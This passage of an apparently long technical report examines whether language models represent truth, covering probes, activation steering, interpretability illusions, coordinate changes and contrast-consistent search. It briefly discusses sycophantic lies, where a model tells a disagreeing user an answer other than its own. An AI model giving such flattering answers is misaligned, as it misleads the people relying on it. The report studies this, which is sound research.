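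Some neuroscientists define representation partly by use. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), a pattern of activity represents something if its function is to convey information about that thing to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns a similar idea into tests for language models. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and an activation could misrepresent the property. Here the property Z is whether a statement is true, h(s) is the activation for the statement s, and the task might be to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE".

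The criterion of information is the easiest to test. Activations carry information about Z if someone can train a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on new data is below some threshold. The loss for a statement is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The amount of information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand, in bits, and H(Z | h) is what remains once the activation is known. If half the statements are true, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15 bits. Since the expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), the activations must carry at least 0.85 bits about truth. Your forecasts would show in the same way that your uncle's advice carries information about share prices.

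To test for use, researchers make the activation less informative about truth, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the output gets worse. Harding writes the edit as a function a and requires that

H(g_Z(a(h(s)))) > H(g_Z(h(s)))

D_KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

for every successful probe g_Z for truth and every successful probe g_Y for any other property Y. The upper condition means that the truth probes become less certain. In the lower one, D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the outputs of all other probes should hardly change.

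The output must also get worse in the expected way. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If "was" rises to 99 per cent instead, the edit has probably disturbed something else.

The example from the start of the report shows why Harding refers to every successful probe. The probe w = (2, −1) gave the activation (1.5, 0.5) a score of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. Subtracting (1, −0.5) moves the activation to (0.5, 1), where the score is 0 and the probability is 0.5, so this probe no longer indicates whether the statement is true. But the difference in means for the same data, (2.5, −0.5), gives the new point a score of 0.75 and a probability of 0.68. If the later layers read the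 activation along that direction, the model would still lean towards "TRUE". A researcher who had checked only the first probe might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the information.

Nobody can check every probe or every other property, so the evidence that a network uses the information is a matter of degree. Harding suggests training many probes that later layers could plausibly resemble, such as small linear ones, and treating them as a sample. Researchers can also compare the edit with random edits of the same size, as Elazar and colleagues did.

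Testing for misrepresentation requires the opposite edit, one that moves the probes' outputs towards the correct label. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If moving the activation towards "noun" makes the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, that explanation is probably right. A similar test for truth could use a false statement that the model classifies as true, and check whether moving the statement's activation towards "false" corrects the answer. An activation that carries no information about truth would fail this test, because it contains no error to correct.

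Harding intends the criteria to apply to parts of a system and makes no claim about what the whole system believes. Herrmann and Levinstein later included use by the network among their requirements for a belief-like representation.

### Changing activations along a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark carried out the best-known early experiments of this kind, on Meta's LLaMA-2 models from 2023. They first looked for the activations that affected the model's answer. Their prompt gave two labelled examples, one true and one false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. Then they reran the Chicago version many times, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from the Toronto version, and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the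 model's answer.

Replacements mattered in three places. Those at the city's name probably just changed which city the model was processing, and those at the end of the prompt changed an answer that the model had already computed. The third place was the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where the model could have combined the city with the country. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the model stored whether the statement was true there.

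Replacing a whole activation changes everything it encodes, including the city. Their edits along the truth direction alone come closer to what Harding asks for, because they are meant to change only one property and still change the model's answer as expected, from "FALSE" to "TRUE" or the reverse.

The experiments also showed that a direction's accuracy in classifying statements does not determine its effect on the model's answers. The difference in means was only about as accurate as logistic regression but had more effect. According to Marks and Tegmark, this could happen because logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce interference when the direction for some other feature is not at right angles to the direction for truth. The tilted direction is good for reading truth but differs from the one along which truth varies. Lee and colleagues accordingly list as separate claims that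 a probe can measure a feature and that adding a vector can change it. A 2024 proof connects the two claims, but only for a model's last layer, and Marks and Tegmark worked with a middle one.

They also checked that the direction did not just separate probable text from improbable text. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated strongly (0.85) with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. A direction that tracked probable text would therefore tend to classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

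### Edits that work through unused pathways

Editing a direction can change the model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use what that direction encodes. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion. It arises when a direction combines a part that varies with the feature but has no effect on the output with a dormant part that could affect the output but hardly varies in normal use.

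Suppose a network's activations consist of three numbers, (x, y, z), where x and z are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and y is always 0. The later layers compute z + 2y and output "TRUE" if the result is positive, so the output normally depends only on z. A probe along the direction (1, 1, 0) separates true from false statements perfectly because x does. Moving a false statement, (−1, 0, −1), along this direction until its projection matches that of a true statement gives (0, 1, −1). The later layers then compute −1 + 2 = 1, and the model outputs "TRUE". The direction passes both the probing test and the intervention test, but the intervention works only because it gives y a value that y never normally has.

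Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2, including in a task where the model completes a sentence with one of two names. A researcher can check for them by replacing only the part of the direction that later layers read. In the example, that part is y, which is 0 for both statements, so nothing would change. A researcher could also detect the problem in this example with Harding's conditions, because a probe that reads z would still classify the edited statement as false. Those conditions would not help if the information the model uses were in an activation at another token.

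Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations that most people would accept as correct. They blamed the examples found in practice on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. But even if such illusions are rare, a change in the model's answer isn't enough to rule one out. The evidence is stronger if the edited activation also stays within the range the model normally produces.

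### Truth or the model's preferred answer

Even if an edit works through the model's normal pathways, the model might still be using something other than truth. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that directions which seem to represent correctness, safety or social bias actually reflect the probability the model assigns to each answer. They call the set of outputs that give the same answer an answer basin, and the total probability of those outputs the basin's mass. If a model asked for the capital of Australia outputs "Sydney" with a probability of 0.4, "It's Sydney" with 0.2 and various forms of "Canberra" with 0.4, the Sydney basin has a mass of 0.6.

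Because good models usually give more probability to correct answers, a probe for correctness and a probe for probability mass will mostly agree. Yu and colleagues separated the two by training probes on selected pairs of answers. In one condition, the model gave much more probability to the correct answer in each pair, and in the other it gave much more to the wrong one. The labels were accurate in both, so each probe learned to score correct answers above wrong ones. The researchers then tested both probes on the same new questions and compared them with a simple baseline, the average log-probability of each answer. In all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, the first probe did better than the baseline and the second did worse. The second probe had learned to give higher scores to answers the model gave less probability.

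Yu and colleagues trained another probe only on pairs of wrong answers, teaching it to score the more probable one higher. On new multiple-choice science questions, this probe picked the correct answer 78 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50 per cent for the baseline.

They found the same pattern when they edited activations. In Gemma-3-4B, they built a vector from the average difference between correct and wrong answers and added it while the model was answering. The vector affected the output by strengthening the model's existing preference, whether that preference was for the correct answer or the wrong one.

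These results are a serious problem for the view that such a direction records the truth, but a less serious one for the view that it records the model's beliefs. If a model mistakenly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, we would expect it to give "Sydney" the larger probability mass, and we would want a belief probe to identify "Sydney" as the answer the model believes. Probability mass and belief differ only when a model has some reason to output an answer it doesn't take to be true, as in fiction or flattery.

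The training conditions also leave open whether there is a weaker direction for truth alongside the one for answer mass. Yu and colleagues chose pairs with the largest differences in mass, which made mass the easiest thing for a probe to pick up. Many of their experiments used fixed lists of possible answers, while Marks and Tegmark's probes read single statements that did not answer any question. However, Marks and Tegmark's check on probable text doesn't rule out that their probes track answer mass. "The city of Paris is not in France" is a probable sentence, but a good model asked whether it is true would give most of the mass to "FALSE".

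Sycophantic lies are a better test because the model's output differs from its original answer. If a probe trained on other kinds of truth tracks what the model originally took to be true, it should rank these cases well, with an AUROC close to 1. If it tracks the answer the model is about to give, it should rank them backwards, with an AUROC well below 0.5. Ying and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.55, which fits neither account in its simple form.

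## Whether the direction is a fact about the network or about the coordinates

All these experiments treat a truth direction as a definite list of numbers, such as w = (2, −1). But someone could write the same network with different numbers throughout, which would change the list for the truth direction too. If the direction depends on a choice that makes no difference to what the network computes, it is hard to see how it could be a belief, or even a representation.

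### The argument from re-description

Suppose a layer takes weighted sums of an activation h. Its weights form a table of numbers, or matrix, W, and the sums are Wh. Now choose any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect can be undone. Replace every activation h with Ah, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The layer then computes

WA⁻¹Ah = Wh

just as it did before. To keep giving the same scores, a probe must change from w to A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped.

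The matrix A = diag(1, 2) doubles the second number in every activation and leaves the first alone, so the activation (1.5, 0.5) becomes (1.5, 1). The probe's second weight has to be halved to compensate, which changes its weights from (2, −1) to (2, −0.5). The score is still 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

The angles between probes do change, so an angle alone doesn't show whether the network handles the truth of affirmative and negated statements separately. Suppose a researcher trains one probe on each kind of statement and gets (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. This suggests that the network handles the two kinds of truth separately. After the re-description, the probes are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is (1 − 0.25)/1.25 = 0.6, which suggests that the two kinds of truth have a good deal in common.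 Yet the network does the same thing in both cases.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim about a representation is incomplete unless we specify which changes of coordinates it should hold under. An invertible A never changes how many dimensions a set of directions spans or whether a linear probe can separate two classes. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve angles, and of these, scaling changes lengths, including the size of an intervention. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, reports a related theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

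The argument therefore does not undermine the basic finding about truth probes. If a flat boundary separates true statements from false ones in one description, some flat boundary separates them in every other. The numbers in the list w change with the description, but the boundary they specify still divides the statements in the same way. The argument does undermine conclusions that rest on angles, such as the conclusion that two probes have found the same thing because their cosine is high.

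### Which re-descriptions a transformer allows

The example assumed that the layer only takes weighted sums. Real language models do more than that, which limits the choice of A. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which each token's activation is a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Before a layer reads the activation, it usually normalises it. In a common method called RMSNorm, it divides the activation by the root mean square of its numbers:

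RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

Normalisation rules out the change of coordinates A = diag(1, 2). The activation (1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so normalising it changes nothing. In the new coordinates it becomes (1, 2), which has a root mean square of about 1.58, so normalising shrinks it to (0.63, 1.26). Undoing A in the later weights then gives (0.63, 0.63), which is 63 per cent of the right size. The same calculation gives (1, 0) at full size and (0, 1) at half size, so no fixed set of weights can correct all three.

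Rotations cause no such trouble because they preserve length. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream can leave the model's function unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) adds a uniform scaling shared by all layers, which also preserves angles.

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the nonlinear functions inside a layer don't rule out rotations, even though they act on one number at a time. The layer computes W_in x and then applies the nonlinear function to the result. If a rotation Q turns x into Qx and W_in into W_in Qᵀ, the function receives W_in QᵀQx, which equals W_in x. Some models use LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the average of the numbers and so treats one direction differently from the rest,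 but engineers can rewrite these models in the RMSNorm form.

The permitted changes can be narrower still, because RMSNorm usually multiplies each number by a learned gain after the division. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), if the gains remain a separate step, the only rotations and reflections still permitted are those that reorder the numbers, flip their signs, or do both. All the others are permitted again if the gains are merged into the next layer's weights.

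Coordinates can be changed much more freely inside attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on others. Attention turns activations into queries and keys and compares two tokens by the dot product of a query and a key. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the dot products unchanged. In the basic design, so does any invertible linear change to the queries, as long as the keys are changed to compensate. Angles between keys are therefore no guide to what the model computes. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a memory-saving method that discards keys according to their cosines. It could discard different tokens for two sets of weights that otherwise produce identical outputs. Most truth probes read the residual stream, where angles are less arbitrary.

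A researcher can also rewrite the normalisation in new coordinates, by writing "undo A, normalise, redo A" wherever the network normalises. The formula is clumsier, but it describes the same network, even when A is diag(1, 2). In any coordinates, the network divides by the same measure of length, so a researcher who defines angles by that measure will always get the same angles. To that extent, angles in the residual stream are facts about the network. But the network uses the measure only to rescale its activations, so two directions at right angles need not stand for unrelated properties.

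One can also object that training produces a single set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model we have. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say researchers must check whether other training runs produce the same geometry before generalising. The coordinates may not be arbitrary. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), no standard training algorithm treats all equivalent sets of weights alike, so training might favour some descriptions over others.

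### Reading directions and writing directions

Even if we fix the coordinates, the direction that reads out a property may differ from the one that changes it, as Marks and Tegmark suggested in the case of logistic regression. Suppose a network's activations encode whether a statement is true and how familiar its wording is. Making the statement true adds (1, 0) to the activation, and making the wording more familiar adds (1, 1). A truth probe's score should not depend on familiarity, so the probe needs weights such as (1, −1), which give (1, 0) a positive score and (1, 1) a zero.

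Suppose an experimenter adds (1, −1) to an activation, hoping to make the network treat the statement as true. Since (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), this moves the activation two units towards "true" but also one unit towards "unfamiliar". Adding (1, 0) would have moved it only towards "true".

The two sorts of direction also transform differently when a matrix A changes the coordinates. A writing direction v becomes Av, while a reading direction w becomes A⁻ᵀw. If A is diag(1, 2), the writing directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, 2) and (1, −2), whose cosine is −0.6, whereas the same vectors as reading directions become (1, 1/2) and (1, −1/2), whose cosine is 0.6. Because a probe's weights transform like a reading direction and an activation transforms like a writing direction, the result of adding them depends on the coordinates.

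The network can still represent truth if reading it and changing it require different vectors, just as a car has one speed even though the driver reads it from a dial and changes it with the pedals. But "the truth direction" could then mean either vector, and intervening along the wrong one can fail or have side effects even if the network uses its representation of truth.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) considers the model's last step, which gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is a vector for the word. If you multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by A⁻ᵀ, all the probabilities stay the same. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is one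 example. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it does not select any particular inner product.

Park and colleagues therefore chose an inner product based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of male or female with English or French. A causal inner product puts the directions for separable concepts at right angles. They proved that, given enough separable concepts, such an inner product converts the reading direction for each concept into its writing direction.

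We can do the same for truth and familiarity. If we count them as separable, we want a rule that puts (1, 0) and (1, 1) at right angles. One such rule is

⟨a, b⟩ = a₁b₁ − a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ + 2a₂b₂

which gives 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. Using it amounts to subtracting the second number in each activation from the first, and then taking the ordinary dot product. In these new coordinates the writing direction for truth is still (1, 0), the one for familiarity is (0, 1), and the truth probe, formerly (1, −1), is (1, 0) as well. Reading and writing now use the same direction.

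Park and colleagues looked for such a rule for LLaMA-2 by assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Knowing that a randomly chosen word is French, for example, barely helps you guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the options but leaves d numbers free in d dimensions, and they set these to convenient values without a principled reason.

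Critics have questioned how much the resulting right angles show. Golechha and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found them almost everywhere, including where they should not occur. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers. Truth also fits the framework less easily than gender does, because few single words determine whether a statement is true in the way that "king" determines whether the model is writing about a man.

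*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) changes the intervention instead. It calls adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch". Its alternative, dual steering, adds the weights to the average of the word vectors γ(y), weighted by the model's output probabilities, and then finds the activation that produces the new average. Among all activations with the same probe score, this one changes the output probabilities least. In one test, Gemma-3-4B was continuing a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Adding the weights of a probe for third-person verbs directly to the activation shifted probability to the unrelated word "to", whereas dual steering shifted it from "maintain" to "maintains". The mathematics again applies only where activations directly determine the output probabilities, so the right intervention for a truth direction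 in a middle layer still has to be found by experiment.

### Why linearity should matter to content

There is no obvious reason why a state's content should depend on whether a weighted sum can extract it. If Maria writes "no milk" in a cipher, the note still means that there is no milk, however many steps it takes to decode.

Defenders of linear probes can reply that the network's next layer also starts by taking a weighted sum, as some neuroscientists argue about the brain. But that layer then applies a nonlinear function, and attention multiplies activations by one another, so over several layers a network can also use information that is not laid out along a line. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use this circle in their calculations, and no single direction can replace it.

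Whether a probe finds linear structure also depends on which property the researcher looks for. Lee and colleagues describe probes trained on OthelloGPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent. You can work out a piece's colour from its owner if you also know whose turn it is, so information about colour was available but not linearly encoded. A truth probe might similarly fail because the network encodes some related property from which truth follows.

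Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if we allow unrestricted nonlinear maps from activations to properties, we can fit almost any algorithm to a network. They examined causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers map the network's activations onto the algorithm's variables, change one variable, map the result back, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

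Suppose a network correctly classifies four statements: "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Spain", and the same two with "not". One algorithm for this checks whether the country is right, then reverses the answer if the statement contains "not". To test whether the network uses this algorithm, we label each activation with whether the country is right and whether the statement contains "not". Changing "right" to "wrong" in the labels for "Paris is in France" gives the labels for "Paris is in Spain". We replace the first statement's activation with the second's, and the network answers "FALSE", as the algorithm predicts.

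A rival algorithm stores only whether the statement is true and which country it mentions. These two facts also give each activation its own label. If we start with "Paris is in France" again and change "true" to "false", we get the labels for "Paris is not in France", and the network again outputs "FALSE". Both algorithms pass every test of this kind. They would pass even at the first layer, where the network hasn't yet combined "not" with anything, if we took the activations of all the tokens together. The tests require only that the four activations differ, so that each can have its own label.

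Testing on new statements rules out a map that is just a list of labels, but not one powerful enough to work out the truth for itself. This leaves what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss what a network represents, while unrestricted maps can find structure that isn't there. (If several maps fit equally well, there may be no fact about which is right, a possibility philosophers call indeterminacy.)

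Linearity is therefore better understood as a limit on the researcher's tools than as a condition for having content. A more natural limit would allow whatever the network's later layers can compute. That would include the circle of weekdays if later layers use it, and exclude a map that does calculations the network never does.

### More than one line for truth

There is evidence that truth itself takes up more than one dimension. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied affirmative and negated statements on six topics, mainly in LLaMA3-8B. They approximated each activation as

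a ≈ μ + τt_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points towards the true statements among the affirmative ones, but towards the false statements among the negated ones.

To see how this works, let μ be zero, t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 1). The four kinds of statement then have these activations:

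| Statement | Activation |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | (1, −1) |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) |

A probe trained only on the affirmative statements will find the direction (1, 1), which gives both negated statements a score of zero. This would explain why the early probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed on negation. A probe with the weights (1, 0) classifies all four statements correctly. In LLaMA3-8B, the general direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements.

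In the table, the second number is 1 for both statements about France and −1 for both about Spain, so it records whether the statement would be true without the "not". A network evaluating "Paris is not in France" can use both the fact that Paris is in France and the fact that the whole statement is false. The second dimension therefore need not be a second kind of truth. The network may instead take the same attitude to two propositions, one of which is part of the other.

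Adding German translations and statements with "and" or "or" did not reveal another important dimension. But when Bürger and colleagues removed the two-dimensional plane from the activations, they could still separate true and false statements about cities, apparently using features specific to that topic. They therefore claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. That number stays the same under any invertible A, but the share of the variation that the two dimensions account for depends on the coordinates. It was about 10 per cent in the raw activations and more than 60 per cent after the researchers averaged out differences unrelated to truth. They did not test interventions, so the results do not show how the model uses either direction.

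Falsehood may also divide into kinds. A small exploratory study of Google's Gemma 3 4B in 2026 compared ordinary false statements with impossible ones. For each of 15 topics, it used a truth, an ordinary falsehood, an improbable claim, an anomalous sentence and a necessary falsehood. A truth probe separated the impossible statements from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.93. If impossible statements were simply the most false, the probe should also have ranked them as more false than ordinary falsehoods, but it usually did the reverse (AUROC 0.20). A separate probe for impossibility perfectly distinguished impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods on topics left out of its training.

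The model's answers did not reflect this distinction, as it labelled 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods "contradiction". The truth and impossibility directions were nearly at right angles, but so are almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this is weak evidence that they are independent. The study covered only 15 topics and one model, with no interventions, and is best taken as a reason to look further. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some support, finding that models' activations reflect human judgments of how plausible an event is. The researchers compared sentences about commonplace, improbable and impossible events in several models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, according to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026).

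### Beliefs along a curve

A representation may also follow a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533,460,689", and studied its predictions of the next number. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities closely matched the distribution. Sarfati and colleagues call the model's estimates of the distribution's average and spread its beliefs.

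As the average rose from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a smooth curve, which is an example of a manifold. Linear probes distinguished the averages with accuracies from 87 per cent in the first layer to 99 per cent in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 was less reliable on pairs further along the curve. The direction that separates neighbouring values changes along the curve, so no single direction describes the whole range.

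The curve also matters for interventions. On a semicircle from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) through (0, 1), the halfway point is (0, 1), but the midpoint of the straight line between the ends is (0, 0), which is not on the semicircle. When Sarfati and colleagues moved activations in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700, the model's predictions around 500 were far too spread out. Following the curve instead changed the average and kept the spread much closer to what it should have been.

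These beliefs are numerical estimates about a list, so the experiment doesn't show that activations for true and false sentences lie on a curve. Even if they did, a linear probe could still separate the clearest cases, which would be at the curve's two ends. But a sentence the model was unsure about would not lie on the straight line between the true and false sentences. Moving an activation halfway along that line might then produce a state the model never normally enters, instead of one in which it is undecided.

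### Whether plurality counts against belief

If a network represents truth along several directions, or along a curve, then no single line in activation space is the vehicle of every judgement that something is true, but the network could still have beliefs. Maria's belief that the milk has run out may involve one pattern of brain activity that guides what she says and another that guides what she puts on the shopping list. If both patterns change when she finds a second carton, we would naturally say that she had one belief with two vehicles.

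If Maria kept telling Omar that there was no milk while pouring it into her coffee, we would be unsure what she believed. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly make uniformity across topics one of their criteria for a belief-like representation. In a language model, the different truth directions need to work together. If a researcher moved "Paris is in France" towards "false" along one direction, the model's answers about "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is in Spain or France" should change to fit.

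The existing evidence is mixed. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on one sort of truth worked well on four others, which suggests a good deal of coordination, but failed almost completely on sycophantic lies. If they failed because the model has a separate state for what it tells a user who disagrees, that need not count against belief, since people also keep track of both what they say and what they think. It would count against belief if the model had several such states and nothing made any one of them its own view.

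## Other properties that coincide with truth

If a network does represent something along the direction a probe has found, it might be truth or another property that the true sentences in the probe's training data share. "Paris is in France" is true, and it is also commonly believed, accepted by geographers and printed in textbooks. "Paris is in Spain" is none of these. Sentences like these would get the same training labels whichever of these properties we used to label them.

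### Why labels favour settled facts

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this problem affects any probe trained on labelled sentences. The experimenters need sentences that the model is in a position to know about, and they also need to label each one correctly. The second requirement is the harder one. It excludes "France is hexagonal", "We are morally responsible for our choices" and any scientific claim still under debate. The sentences that remain state settled facts or plain errors, and on these truth agrees with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven, including:

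- true and contains no negation
- true and commonly believed
- true and easy to verify online
- true or asserted in textbooks
- true or ambiguous
- accepted by the scientific community
- believed by some particular person

Azaria and Mitchell's dataset shows how this happens. For five of their six topics, they made a true sentence from one row of a reference table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a false one by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth topic, they asked ChatGPT for scientific facts that are "well known to humans", and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell removed 48 facts that at least one checker questioned. These sensible precautions left almost no sentences on which truth and common belief could differ. One of the few was "Humans have five senses: sight,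 smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is widely believed but not clearly true. If such a sentence is labeled "true", a probe for common belief will do better on it than a probe for truth.

Azaria and Mitchell tested some alternative explanations. In OPT-6.7b, a model from Meta, their classifier's accuracy averaged 71 per cent at its best layer, ranging from 61 per cent on animals to 81 per cent on cities. The same kind of classifier averaged only 54 per cent when they trained it on BERT's activations, so the wording of the sentences probably revealed little about whether they were true. They also compared the probability OPT assigned to each sentence after "It is true that" and after "It is false that". Choosing the more probable version was correct 56 per cent of the time.

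Even if a network does represent truth, a probe trained on settled facts may detect a different property. Suppose the first number in each activation encodes truth and the second encodes common belief, three times as strongly. True training sentences have the activation (1, 3) and false ones have (−1, −3), so the difference in means is (2, 6). A probe with these weights classifies all the training sentences correctly. "Bats are blind" is false but widely believed, so its activation is (−1, 3). The probe gives it a score of −2 + 18 = 16 and classifies it as true.

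Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier trained on cows standing in grass and camels standing on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise sand instead of camels. This is easy to fix, because anyone can photograph a cow on a beach. The equivalent for truth is a sentence that is true but lacks the other property, or is false but has it, and researchers have to know which of these it is before they can label it.

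### The negation tests

The easiest alternative to test is "true and contains no negation". Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30b, a Meta model from 2023, and added a dataset of 10,000 sentences about capital cities. They trained ten classifiers for each test and kept the best. They then tested the classifiers on negations of the original sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

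| Accuracy (%) | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, after some training on negations | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |

The classifiers in the first two rows were trained without any scientific facts. The training data for the third row included the affirmative versions of the facts used in the test, plus 550 negated statements about companies.

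A classifier that had learned nothing useful about negated sentences would be right half the time. One that ignored the word "not" would classify each negated sentence the same way as the original, and would be right only about 18 per cent of the time. The figures in the second row are in between, as if "not" had reversed about a third of the classifications. The classifiers were therefore detecting something that often stays the same when a sentence is negated. Marks and Tegmark later suggested one candidate, close association. Beijing and China are as closely associated in "Beijing is not in China" as in "Beijing is in China".

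Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes were probably not finding truth. The second row supports this well, but the third is weaker evidence because the 550 negations made up only about 3 per cent of the training sentences. A classifier could do badly on all of them and still fit the rest.

### Contrast-consistent search

If labels cause the problem, one might try to do without them. The method that Burns and colleagues introduced, called contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Because CCS needs no labels, researchers can train it on questions that nobody knows the answer to. It works like this:

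1. Take a yes-or-no question and write it out with each answer, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair.
2. Run both texts through the model and save an activation for each, usually the one for the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word comes last.
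4. Train a probe to turn each activation into a probability. Call the results p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

5. To answer a question, average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5. (The losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so someone has to decide that separately.)

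The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. Some examples show why CCS needs both:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

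A probe trained with only the consistency loss could answer 0.5 to everything, and one trained with only the confidence loss could answer 0 to everything. The last two rows illustrate Levinstein and Herrmann's point that a probe's probabilities do not measure the model's degree of belief. Training pushes the probe from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.99 and 0.01 no matter how uncertain the model is.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2 per cent across five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent on the other tasks. They took this as evidence that models may represent truth in the same way across tasks.

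They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to see whether CCS could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. This suggests that the model's activations may have represented right answers that it didn't output. Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have lowered the model's accuracy.

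### Low loss without truth

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b with simpler pairs, each a plain sentence and its negation. The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the runs the paper reports in detail, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. The lowest possible score is 50 per cent, because researchers can swap "true" and "false" if a probe does worse than that.

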